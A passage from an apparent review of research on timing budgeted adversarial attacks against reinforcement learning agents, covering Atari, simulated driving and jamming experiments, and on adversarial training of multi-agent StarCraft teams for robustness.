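A single attack is never the best choice, because it scores higher than no attack only if λ is below 2 and higher than two attacks only if λ is above 9. The adversary should attack twice if λ is below 5.5 and not at all if it is above. No value of λ therefore leads it to the best plan for B = 1, which is to reverse the third move.

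If the limit of one attack per episode applies only on average, the adversary can do much better by tossing a coin before the first move to decide whether to carry out the two-attack plan or do nothing. Half of the episodes then contain two attacks and the other half none, and the agent's average return is −4.5 instead of −1.

Even this plan is hard to learn by penalizing attacks. It is optimal only when the penalty λ is 5.5, where it ties with never attacking and with always attacking twice, so training may settle on any of the three. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a task where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. The only weights that make the right policy optimal also make every other policy optimal.

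A limit that must hold in every episode needs a different method. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) enforces such a limit on safety costs by adding the remaining budget to the state, as Mannor and colleagues' recursion does. Yu and colleagues' adversary does not observe how many attacks it has made.

Choosing λ also takes some trial and error, because it is hard to calculate which penalty gives a desired number of attacks. Yu and colleagues suggest starting near the average reward the agent could lose per step. In Riverraid, an undisturbed agent scored 12,912 in about 1,773 steps, or 7.3 per step, and they used λ = 10.

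### Results on Atari

The agents were pretrained DQNs, and the adversary was a DQN with the same architecture. The perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The agent saw the last four frames at once, but the adversary could alter only the newest.

In the main comparison, the adversary trained for 200 million frames, as many as the agent. The researchers then ran random timing and both rules at the learned adversary's attack rate. The table gives the agent's average score over ten episodes.

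| Game | Steps attacked | No attack | Random timing | Value rule | Preference rule | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1063 | 1292 | 1018 | 398 | 104 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 12,912 | 8981 | 7014 | 3495 | 446 |

Learned timing did the most damage in every game. In Pong, it made the agent lose every point in all ten episodes. In Riverraid, random timing removed 30% of the score, the preference rule 73% and the learned adversary 97%. Since every method used the same kind of perturbation at the same rate, the differences come from timing. Each result comes from only ten episodes, however, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. In Space Invaders, the agent scored higher under random attacks than with none, which is almost certainly noise.

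The preference rule beat random timing in all four games, a comparison missing from the 2017 paper. The value rule was no better than random timing in Pong, the one game in which Kos and Song had found it very effective. Their agent had learned with a different algorithm, and they attacked about a tenth of the frames instead of 3.9%, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

In all four games, the learned adversary attacked at steps with a wide range of Q-values and preference scores, rather than mainly at those with the highest, so it was not just copying one of the rules.

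These results concern average attack rates. The learned adversary's rate in Riverraid varied between episodes, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and nothing stopped it from exceeding 17.9%. The rates are also not very low, since 3.9% of a 1,000-step episode is 39 perturbations.

### Short training and small budgets

Yu and colleagues also trained adversaries for only 10 million frames, a twentieth of the agent's training, with five different penalties per attack, from 0.001 to 10. This was enough in Pong, where an adversary that attacked on 5.3% of steps reduced the score to −20.5. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and a fifth game, Battlezone, learned timing was usually competitive with the simple rules but not clearly better.

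With longer training, the adversary did more damage with fewer attacks. In Space Invaders with λ = 1, it attacked 26.0% of steps after the short training, and the agent scored 714 points. After the full training, it attacked 10.3% of steps, and the agent scored 104 points. A threshold rule needs no training, so whether the gain from training is worth the computation depends on how often the adversary will be used.

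With the short training, simple rules did better at small budgets. Yu and colleagues give the example of Riverraid with fewer than 20% of steps attacked, and suggest that a small budget leaves less need for strategy. The tree example is evidence against this, since two well-chosen attacks were enough to beat both rules there. A simpler explanation is that there were hardly any learned adversaries to compare with the rules at low attack rates, because none of the five attack penalties produced a Riverraid adversary that attacked less than 27.8% of steps on average. The fully trained adversary attacked 17.9% of steps and easily beat the rules.

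Some evidence comes from much smaller budgets. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learned adversary needed three perturbations to defeat the agent within one life in Pong or Breakout. It did better than the preference rule, a general-purpose method that needed six in Pong and five in Breakout, but worse than a method that relied on knowledge of the game, which needed only two.

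### When the perturbations often fail

The Atari results above assume that the adversary can read the agent's network to make perturbations. Yu and colleagues also tested an adversary without this access. Its perturbations and the scores for the two rules both came from a substitute, a second DQN trained on the same game from a different random start. The attack therefore relied on perturbations made with the substitute also fooling the real agent.

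Learned timing worked in Pong, where attacks on 3.1% of steps lowered the score to −17.2. No method beat random timing outside Pong. In Seaquest, an adversary that attacked 39% of steps left the agent with 1,252 points, almost the same as its score of 1,280 without attacks.

Yu and colleagues conclude that decisive steps do not transfer easily from one agent to another, but their experiment doesn't really establish this. They also report that more of the perturbations failed in these games, and suspect that this is why all the methods performed alike. If an attack at a decisive step usually leaves the agent's action unchanged, even perfect timing will look no better than chance. The adversaries had also trained for only 10 million frames.

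In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) used an adversary that learned when to corrupt an agent's sensor readings from only the states, the agent's actions and the rewards. Two of their three kinds of corruption, blanking out the readings and blurring them, require no knowledge of the agent's network. They tested two agents on each of three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm, collecting bananas and driving a small car.

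Learned timing was much better than random in most of these tests. With a DQN controlling the robot arm, the return was 30.2 without perturbations, 22.8 with random timing and 6.4 with learned timing. This suggests that an adversary can learn good timing without access to the agent's internals, as long as its perturbations have an effect. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Yang and colleagues specify a cap of 40 perturbations per episode only for random timing.

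The learned adversary did no better overall than the preference rule, however. The rule cut the robot arm's return to 5.2, slightly lower than the learned adversary did. Across the six combinations of task and agent, the learned adversary did more damage than the rule in one, less in three and the same in two, and the differences were small. A modified preference rule, which adjusts the weight of each action as it goes along, did the most damage in all six. Both rules need the agent's Q-values or action probabilities, so the learned adversary matched the original rule with less information.

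### A blind schedule that beat learned timing

Haroon and colleagues recently tested a jamming adversary that is penalized for attacking. While the adversary jams the controller's link, the machine keeps repeating the last command it received. They trained the adversary against four controllers for each of three simulated machines and measured how many seconds of jamming it took to cause a crash.

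The learned adversary was compared with two simple methods. One jams in regular bursts, whatever the machine is doing. The other is a greedy rule, which predicts the machine's next state under the old command and jams for as long as allowed if the machine would become less stable. The greedy rule uses the same state information as the learned adversary but predicts only one step ahead. The table gives the results for a simulated drone, averaged over the episodes that ended in a crash. The first controller is standard, and the other three had learned to send commands less often.

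| Average time between commands | Regular bursts | Greedy rule | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 s | 1.99 s | 2.07 s | 0.76 ± 0.10 s |
| 0.11 s | 0.60 s | 1.56 s | 1.07 ± 0.87 s |
| 0.21 s | 0.64 s | 1.85 s | 1.24 ± 0.75 s |
| 0.26 s | 0.92 s | 1.83 s | 0.65 ± 0.20 s |

Learned timing beat the greedy rule against all four controllers but lost to regular bursts against two. Haroon and colleagues think the rhythm of the bursts happened to match the timing of those two controllers. They also blame their reward design, which gave the adversary a fixed bonus whenever the machine became even slightly less stable. This encouraged the adversary to keep jamming a machine that was still close to balance.

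On the pendulum, there was little to learn about timing. The greedy rule already jammed continuously until the pendulum fell, which used the least budget. The learned adversary took about as long to topple it. Timing mattered more for a cart balancing a pole. In one episode, the learned adversary waited about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then jammed in a single burst until the pole fell.

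Haroon and colleagues count a learned adversary as strategic only if it needs less jamming than both simple methods, by a margin that is large compared with the variation between its training runs. The learned adversary met this standard for four of the 12 controllers, one of them only marginally. But it was more reliable than either simple method, crashing all 12 in every test episode. The greedy rule failed to crash the drone's standard controller in 42% of episodes, and regular bursts failed to crash the pendulum's standard controller in 97%.

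## How does an adversary learn under a hard cap on perturbations?

Unlike a penalty for each perturbation, a hard cap guarantees that the adversary makes at most B perturbations in every episode. The program counts them and ignores any further requests after the Bth.

### A switch and a choice

In the most developed designs, the adversary receives the state, the agent's intended action, and the number of perturbations left at each step. The intended action comes from first running the frozen agent on the true observation. The adversary then outputs a number that acts as a switch and a choice of perturbation, often given as the wrong action that the perturbation should induce. If the number is above zero and the budget is not empty, a separate procedure makes the perturbation and the count falls by one. Otherwise the agent acts undisturbed.

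The adversary could learn to predict a deterministic agent's intended action from the state, so receiving that action as an input mainly saves it some learning. But it can't infer its remaining budget from the state, and the exact recursion shows that the best decision depends on that budget.

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), a learned policy picks one agent from a team to perturb and the action to trick it into taking.

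### Searching ahead for a critical point

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced two capped adversaries in 2020. The first, the critical point attack, searches for the right moment instead of learning it:

1. Train a network in advance to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. At each step, predict where the agent will be M steps later if nothing disturbs it.
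3. For every possible sequence of N wrong actions starting now, predict where the agent would be instead.
4. Compare the two predictions on a measure of danger, and attack if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The researcher has to define a measure of danger for each task. For a simulated racing car, it was the distance from the centre of the road. The search tried 200 steering angles at each step and looked three steps ahead, because a wrong turn takes a moment to have an effect. In one run, every angle looked harmless at step 36, so the adversary waited. At step 64, it found an angle that would put the car in danger by step 67, and it attacked.

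The search usually needed only one perturbation to make the car crash or lose control, while the preference rule of Lin and colleagues needed about 80 in a 400-step episode. Their rule tended to attack on straight stretches, where the agent strongly preferred one action because it was collecting a lot of reward, although a mistake there did little harm. The search tended to attack as the car approached a corner.

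The search has two weaknesses. With 200 angles, planning two wrong actions instead of one means comparing 40,000 sequences. The adversary also attacks at the first step that passes the threshold, without checking whether a later step would be better, so the threshold needs tuning. In Breakout, only thresholds between 23 and 43 worked well.

The second method, the antagonist attack, replaces the search with reinforcement learning. The antagonist outputs a switch, which sets whether to perturb, and a wrong action. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. It needs no predictive model or measure of danger. On simulated robots, it needed one perturbation to bring down Hopper, two for the inverted pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah. A step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five perturbations take about 20 milliseconds.

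The antagonist sees the state but not how many perturbations it has left, so it can't become more selective as its budget shrinks. It may also keep trying to perturb the agent after the budget has run out. Its perturbation method reliably produced the chosen action, whereas later adversaries had to allow for perturbations that fail.

### Making a car crash at a left turn

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, added the two missing inputs, the remaining budget and the agent's intended action. Their agent drives a simulated car that must turn left across traffic at a junction without lights. At each of up to 30 steps, it decides how hard to accelerate or brake, based on its own motion and that of the six nearest vehicles. The adversary falsifies these observations, and solves

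maximize E[Σ γᵗcₜ], subject to Σ xₜ ≤ B and ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step,

where cₜ is 1 if the car crashes at step t and 0 otherwise, xₜ is 1 if the adversary acts, and δₜ is the perturbation.

The adversary earns reward only for crashes. The agent is rewarded for speed as well as safety, so an adversary that reversed the agent's reward could do well by making the car slow down. The results support this choice. An agent trained with PPO earned almost the same average reward when random target actions guided the attack (16.9) as it did against the learned adversary (15.7), but its crash rate was 46% in the first case and 96% in the second.

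The adversary trains with PPO against a frozen agent, and each training episode ends as soon as the budget is spent. Otherwise, an adversary that spent its last perturbation at step 10 of 30 would add 20 steps to the training data in which its choice of whether to perturb had no effect. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2023) had already used a similar technique.

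The table compares the capped adversary with one that learned the same way but had to perturb every step. Each crash rate comes from 100 test episodes, and the average number of perturbations is in brackets. FNI-RL is a training method designed for safer driving.

| Driver's training method | No attack | Attack at every step | Capped attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
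| SAC | 0% | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

The capped adversary caused nearly as many crashes as the uncapped one, using between a sixth and a ninth of the perturbations, so most of the uncapped adversary's perturbations were unnecessary. But the experiment doesn't show that learned timing works better than random timing, because no baseline placed two or three perturbations at random steps. The random baseline attacked at every step and randomized only the action it tried to cause.

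Fan and colleagues combine crashes and perturbations in one score by multiplying the crash rate by e^(−0.05n), where n is the average number of perturbations. The capped attack on the PPO driver scores 0.85 and the uncapped one scores 0.41. This twofold advantage depends heavily on the constant 0.05. With a constant of 0.01, the capped attack would score only 14% higher.

The paper's summary gives a collision rate of more than 90% in most cases, with about three perturbations. But only 11 of the 24 rates, which cover three traffic densities, four drivers and two ways of computing the perturbations, are above 90%. The rates were between 64% and 84% in light traffic and between 88% and 98% in heavy traffic. An adversary that could replace the driver's action did little better in light traffic, with 70% to 84%, so the lower rates there probably reflect a shortage of cars to hit.

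Fan and colleagues also varied the cap while attacking the FNI-RL driver:

| Cap, B | Crash rate | Average perturbations used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 86% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 86% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 88% | 3.3 |
| 9 | 94% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 94% | 3.0 |

Raising the cap barely changed the average number of perturbations used, partly because a crash ends the episode. The higher cap may still have helped in episodes where the first few perturbations failed. Fan and colleagues suggest another reason for the eight-point difference, which is that a larger cap lets the adversary explore more during training. Some of the difference could also be chance, with 100 episodes per setting.

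They say they ablate each component, but the experiments vary only the cap and the traffic, so it is unclear how much the adversary gains from seeing its remaining budget or from ending episodes early.

### Why a small budget is hard to explore

An adversary with a small cap can use up its perturbations before it reaches the steps that matter. Before training, a switch that turns on above zero is on about half the time. With a budget of B = 4 perturbations, the adversary therefore runs out after eight steps on average. The chance that it has any left is 17% after 10 steps and about one in 800 after 20. If the car crosses the traffic late in the episode, the adversary hardly ever gets to try an attack there. Ending the episode when the budget runs out also prevents it from seeing those steps. Starting with a switch that is usually off would be a simple way to reduce this problem.

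In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues instead gave the adversary an expert to imitate. They collected attacks by adversaries trained with the 2024 method, kept only those that caused a crash, and discarded many of the steps without a perturbation. From 250,000 examples, they trained networks to copy the attackers' decisions. A new adversary then learned with PPO, with a penalty for departing from the expert. The weight of the penalty is

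β = η × (best possible return − recent average return)ᵏ

where η and k are constants. The penalty is strong while the adversary is doing badly and fades as it improves. The researchers also tightened the reward, so that the adversary earned nothing for a crash unless an attack had caused it.

They tested the method on the left turn and on merging from a slip road. With B = 4 and a tight limit on perturbation size, the expert by itself made the PPO driver crash in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. The table gives average crash rates and their variation over five training runs.

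| Driver and task | Plain PPO adversary | With expert |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% ± 9.7 | 63.7% ± 10.3 |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% ± 0.6 | 82.5% ± 3.1 |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% ± 12.9 | 81.2% ± 3.9 |
| SAC, merging | 69.8% ± 4.0 | 70.3% ± 2.5 |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% ± 22.9 | 80.5% ± 0.6 |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% ± 3.3 | 56.0% ± 5.9 |

The expert helped on the left turn, where plain training was erratic. The largest gain by far was against the TD3 driver. Two simpler ways of using the expert reached 80% and 78% against that driver, so the fading penalty was not essential. On merging, the expert made almost no difference against two drivers and made the adversary perform worse against the third. The formula for β may be partly responsible, because it measures how well the adversary is doing and not whether the expert would do better. An adversary that struggles therefore stays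 tied to the expert even when the expert is worse.

### Damage that arrives after the budget is gone

Ending the episode when the adversary uses its last perturbation creates a problem with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decision caused a result. Suppose the adversary has one perturbation left and can use it in one of two situations. Using it in the first causes an immediate crash with probability 0.3, while using it in the second causes a crash with probability 0.8, but only after several more steps. Because the episode ends before the later crash can happen, the adversary earns 0.3 on average in the first situation and nothing in the second, so it learns to prefer the less effective attack.

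The adversary could also learn never to use its last perturbation, because the episode continues while one is left and a delayed crash still counts. A cap of four would then work like a cap of three.

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) accounts for delayed crashes with an extra observation window. If the last perturbation doesn't cause a crash immediately, the episode runs for a fixed number of further steps, and any crash in that window counts as a success. The window must be long enough for the damage to appear, but a very long one would also reward the adversary for crashes that would have happened anyway. A researcher could instead let every episode run to its natural end and leave the steps after the last perturbation out of the adversary's update. This would keep delayed crashes without adding useless decisions to the training data, but it would take more simulation time.

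STA, the Split Temporal Adversary, has the same three inputs as the 2024 adversary. Its switch determines when it attacks, and its choice determines which sensor it delays. The simulated car steers using a camera and numerical data on its speed and planned route. An attack replaces the current data from one of these sources with its data from ten steps earlier. Both readings are genuine, but the driving agent combines a current image with old numerical data, or an old image with current numerical data.

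The two outputs create another credit problem. When the switch is off, the choice of sensor has no effect, so a crash at that point says nothing about whether the choice was good. In the 2024 method, PPO updates both outputs at every step. Xiong and Chang update the choice only from steps at which the adversary acted:

loss = switch loss + xₜ × choice loss

### How much does timing matter for sensor delays?

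Xiong and Chang trained the adversary against four frozen drivers. One was trained with DARRL, a method for making drivers withstand false observations, and the last uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The table gives crash rates in dense traffic. The noise attack also learned when to act, but it altered the observations with calculated noise instead of delaying them.

| Driver | No attack | Random delays, one sensor | Random delays, both sensors | Learned noise attack | STA |
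|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Vision-language model | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 62% |

Against the PPO driver, STA caused more than twice as many crashes as the noise attack and used fewer perturbations per episode (24.2 versus 29.4). Against the SAC driver, the two attacks differed by 1.4 points, which is well within chance for 250 test episodes. Against DARRL, the noise attack did much better than STA.

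In Xiong and Chang's experiments, DARRL crashed about twice as often as the PPO driver under the noise attack and about half as often under STA. They conclude from the DARRL result that a driver can resist altered observations and still be vulnerable to delays, but these crash rates suggest nearly the opposite. They also write that they trained every driver on undisturbed observations, so their version of DARRL may have lacked the training that is supposed to make it robust.

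The comparison with random delays is more informative about timing. Random delays to one sensor caused hardly any crashes, even though they used almost the whole budget and more perturbations than STA. Part of STA's advantage may come from choosing the right sensor, but that can't explain the result for the vision-language driver, where the adversary could delay only the camera. There, random delays caused crashes in at most 2% of episodes, and learned delays in 62%. However, the reported variation in the number of perturbations is nearly identical to that in the PPO experiment for all four attacks, which may be a copying error, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

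None of these attacks is sparse, because the budget of 30 perturbations covers at least 60% of the steps in an episode of at most 50 steps. In the left-turn experiments, the budget covered about 10%. An adversary with the larger budget mainly chooses which steps to leave unperturbed. It can also group its delays into long runs. If delays occur at random with a 60% chance at each step, a run lasts only 2.5 steps on average before the driver gets a current reading. Longer runs may be one reason why learned delays did so much more harm than random ones.

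### Scattered moments or one short burst?

Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, question the assumption, common in work on attack timing, that the best attack picks out a few separate moments. They point out that an attacker who wants to strike at scattered moments must be able to interfere at any time, which is often unrealistic. Their attack, SequΛ, perturbs the agent only during one short window of consecutive steps. On simulated MuJoCo robots, it was as effective as attacks at scattered steps, and they found situations in which attacks on separate key moments did too little damage.

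An adversary that is free to choose any B steps can choose consecutive ones, so restricting an optimal adversary to a window can never make it stronger. The result is therefore evidence about the methods that look for key moments, which often score each step separately. A robot may recover from one wrong movement but fall after four in a row. The critical point attack of 2020 already allowed for this by planning two consecutive wrong actions in Pong and Breakout, where one was not enough to make the paddle miss the ball.

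A window is also much easier to search for. The 40-step example with B = 4 has only 37 windows, compared with 91,390 ways to choose any four steps. In other tasks, though, restricting the attack to a window can exclude the best attack. In the three-move tree where both simple rules failed, the best attack reverses the first and third moves but not the second.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, provide more evidence on spacing, but from fixed schedules rather than learned timing. They tested four agents that learn an internal model of how their surroundings change (a world model) and carry a memory of the situation from step to step. The table gives average scores on four control tasks under an attack that makes the agent's reading of the current image conflict with its model's prediction. The scores are averaged over several perturbation sizes, with a maximum possible score of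 1.

| Frames attacked | Dreamer | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Dreamer-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.585 | 0.607 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
| First half of the episode | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Second half | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.783 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.946 |

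The second, third and fourth rows involve the same number of perturbations, and attacking the first half did the most harm to all four agents. The researchers think that early attacks corrupt the agent's memory, which misleads it after the attack has stopped. Another, simpler reason may be that rewards build up over the episode, so an agent that falls early misses more of them. The advantage of attacking early depended on the type of attack. When the perturbations targeted the agent's value estimates, attacking alternate frames did as much harm to both R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE as attacking the first half.

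Wider spacing made the attack much weaker. When the attack covered every second frame, Dreamer scored 0.118 less than it did under random noise on the same schedule. Halving the number of perturbations, to every fourth frame, reduced the difference to 0.016, probably because three clean images in a row were enough for the agent to correct its memory. An evenly spaced schedule ignores what the agent is doing, so a learned adversary might still find single frames that matter. But against an agent that recovers this quickly, the adversary would have to account for how each perturbation adds to the one before, and a few perturbations close together may do more harm than the same number placed at the best separate moments.

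## Does training against a budgeted adversary make an agent more robust?

Training against an adversary with an episode budget makes an agent much more robust to new adversaries of the same kind. It helps less against other kinds of disturbance, and it has usually reduced performance only slightly when nothing disturbs the agent. Most of the evidence comes from teams of cooperating agents in a video game, because most studies of attack timing kept the agent's policy fixed.

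### A limit of K altered actions

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, defined a limited adversary for teams. The members of a team share one reward, and each sees only part of the surroundings. At each step, the adversary sees the true state, the actions the members have chosen and the number of attacks it has left. It may then replace some of the actions. If member i chooses aₜⁱ at step t but carries out âₜⁱ, the adversary must obey

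Σ 1[âₜⁱ ≠ aₜⁱ] ≤ K, summed over all steps and all members.

K is the maximum number of actions the adversary can alter per episode. A learned policy picks one member to attack or none, and a fixed rule makes that member take the action with its lowest Q-value.

As in Mannor and colleagues' recursion, the state includes k, the number of attacks left, but here the team members don't observe it. So, unlike the agent in the delivery example, they have to guess whether any attacks are left.

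### Evolving a varied set of attackers

The training method of Yuan and colleagues, ROMANCE, has to stop the adversary from using up its attacks at the start of each episode. It penalizes the adversary for departing from a reference policy, p_ref, that rarely attacks. The best policy under this penalty is

v(a | s, k) ∝ p_ref(a) × exp(Q(s, k, a)/λ)

where a is a choice of whom to attack, if anyone, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is only one member to attack, and the reference policy attacks 5% of the time. If attacking is no better than waiting, the adversary also attacks 5% of the time. It attacks 51% of the time if attacking is better by 3λ, and 89% if it is better by 5λ. An untrained adversary therefore still has attacks left late in the episode, unlike one whose switch starts out on half the time.

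ROMANCE also keeps an archive of attackers, so that the team doesn't overfit to one. In each round, it selects several attackers, favouring those that do the most damage, and trains them further with a bonus for choosing different victims from one another. It adds a new attacker to the archive if its behaviour differs enough from that of the most similar attacker there. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, it removes the oldest attacker. ROMANCE alternates between training the team and training the attackers.

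Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of three to ten units fights an enemy controlled by the game. K was between 4 and 8. All teams learned with QMIX, which combines the members' Q-values into one value for the team. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the six battles.

| Test | No adversary in training | Random attacks | RARL | Adversary population | ROMANCE |
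|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 96 | 87 | 94 | 96 |
| Random attacks | 75 | 76 | 69 | 80 | 83 |
| Evolved attackers | 32 | 53 | 58 | 70 | 83 |

ROMANCE raised the win rate against evolved attackers by 51 percentage points without doing worse in undisturbed battles. This test favored ROMANCE, because the attackers came from the same procedure it trains with. Training on random attacks, with no learned adversary, raised the win rate by 21 points. Against random attacks, ROMANCE did better on average than the team trained on them, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six battles.

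Training with ROMANCE changed the team's behaviour in sensible ways. In one battle, an attack drew a strong unit away from the group. The ordinary team charged without it, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for it to return. When an attack kept the healer from working, the ROMANCE team's healthy units moved in front of the wounded ones.

### More or fewer attacks than in training

An agent trained against one attack budget may face a different one. For one of the battles, Yuan and colleagues took teams trained with K = 8 and varied the number of attacks in the test. The table gives the teams' win rates in per cent.

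| Attacks allowed in the test | No adversary in training | Random attacks | Adversary population | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59 | 69 | 82 | 90 |
| 8 | 27 | 48 | 64 | 82 |
| 10 | 12 | 26 | 43 | 67 |
| 12 | 6 | 15 | 26 | 49 |
| 14 | 3 | 10 | 14 | 42 |

ROMANCE's win rate fell gradually as the number of attacks rose above eight. With 12 attacks, it won about as often as the randomly trained team did with eight. This is good evidence that the team had learned more than how to survive exactly eight attacks. But all the teams with a learned adversary had trained at the same budget, so the experiment can't show which training budget is best for a given test.

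### Attacking the team-mates who come to help

When an adversary attacks one unit at a time, the others can learn to protect it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that also disrupts this protection. It alters the action of one randomly chosen unit, then, for the next three steps, alters the actions of the units most likely to respond. It finds these units by calculating how each unit's Q-values would change if the team learned from the first attack, and picking those whose behaviour would change most. Each attack therefore lasts four steps, like the short windows that Krish and Rahmati studied.

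The adversary uses a planner to choose when to begin. A neural network predicts the next states, from which the planner estimates Δ, the total loss of team value that a burst would cause. It compares a burst now with bursts starting at each of the next 19 steps:

P(begin at step t) = exp(Δₜ/T) / Σ exp(Δₗ/T), summed over l from t to t + 19.

If all 20 starting times are equally harmful, the chance of beginning now is 5%. If starting now would do 1 unit more damage than starting at any other time, the chance rises to 12.5% with a temperature T of 1, 28% with T = 0.5 and almost 100% with T = 0.1. As long as any bursts are left, their number doesn't affect this probability, so the planner doesn't become more selective as its budget shrinks.

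WALL is the training method based on this attack. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested it on the same six battles, against unfamiliar adversaries trained from new random seeds. The table gives average win rates.

| Test | No adversary in training | Random attacks | ROMANCE | WALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7 | 99.3 | 97.0 | 99.4 |
| Random attacks | 78.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 95.9 |
| Evolved attackers | 69.6 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 93.6 |
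| Wolfpack | 39.4 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 93.4 |

WALL did best in every row, including against the evolved attackers that ROMANCE trains with. Against Wolfpack, ROMANCE did much worse than it did against evolved attackers, and no better than the team trained on random attacks. Training against a varied set of attackers therefore gave little extra protection against an attack outside that set.

Some of WALL's advantage may come from harder training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues count attacked steps, whereas Yuan and colleagues count altered actions. In the largest battle, WALL trained against four bursts, totaling 16 steps and up to 52 altered actions. Yuan and colleagues had used eight altered actions there. The difference in counting also affects the comparison between attacks. With a test budget of eight steps in that battle, Wolfpack could alter 26 actions and the evolved attackers only eight. In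 the two battles where both could alter the same number of actions, Wolfpack did more damage to the ordinary team in one and less in the other.

The evolved attackers were also weaker in these experiments than in Yuan and colleagues' original ones. In the battle used for the varying-budget test, with K = 8 in both papers, the attackers cut the ordinary team's win rate to 54% here, compared with 27% in the original experiments.

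### Does well-timed training help?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested directly whether the timing of attacks matters in training. In two battles, they replaced the planner with random starting times and kept the number of attacks the same. The randomly timed attack did less damage to an ordinary team, and teams trained against it were less robust. They measured robustness against planned Wolfpack attacks, which favoured the teams that had trained with the planner.

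Training produced the most robust teams when the adversary's temperature was intermediate (T = 0.5). At a very low temperature, the adversary struck only at the most damaging moments, and the trained teams coped less well with varied attacks. A very high temperature made the timing almost random and also produced weaker teams. Choosing the initial victim at random gave more robust teams than always choosing the agent it would be most harmful to attack. A good training adversary apparently needs to be harmful but not too predictable.

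The training budget had a similar effect. Teams learned too little from a single burst per episode. In a battle between two groups of eight soldiers, training with two bursts worked best, and more bursts made learning harder. In the largest battle, four bursts worked best, which was the most the researchers tried, so the optimum may be higher. The tests used one burst in the eight-soldier battle and two in the largest. The best training budget was therefore at least twice the test budget.

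### Disturbances outside the training budget

The same group later tested ROMANCE and WALL against a different kind of attack. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the adversary divided each team into two groups that could not see each other, and replaced some actions with ones that had as little connection as possible to what the other group was doing. The adversary had no episode budget. The paper's training method, IBAL, uses this attack.

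They also tested two handicaps without an adversary. One disabled a randomly chosen unit, and the other reduced every unit's starting health by 20%. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the six battles.

| Test | No adversary in training | Random actions | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-breaking attack | 6 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 86 |
| One unit disabled | 25 | 33 | 40 | 38 | 80 |
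| 20% less health | 24 | 31 | 37 | 47 | 55 |

ROMANCE and WALL predictably failed against the new attack, since they had trained with visible team-mates and far fewer disturbances. The handicaps are a fairer test of whether the benefits of training carry over to ordinary faults. Training against a budgeted adversary gained only 13 to 23 points over training with no adversary, compared with about 7 or 8 points for training on random actions. In the battle used for the varying-budget test, losing one of five units left ROMANCE with a win rate of 8% and WALL with 7%, although both won at least 83% of the time against evolved attackers.

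IBAL did much better with a unit disabled, probably because its training resembles that situation. A team that often can't see some of its members learns not to depend on them. Lee, Kang and colleagues also used this test to choose some of IBAL's settings, so the 80% may be somewhat inflated. Even so, the type of disturbance in training seems to have mattered more here than whether the adversary had a budget.

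### A budget that corresponds to a level of risk

*ACReL* trains a single agent, and its adversary spends an episode budget on changing transition probabilities. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor δ, keeping the total at 1. No factor may exceed the budget left, η. After the agent reaches its next state, the program divides the budget by the factor for that state:

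ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ / δₜ(sₜ₊₁)

The product of the factors along an episode is therefore at most the initial budget. This product is also the episode's probability with the adversary divided by its probability without the adversary. So an adversary with an initial budget of η can make any episode at most η times as likely as it normally is.
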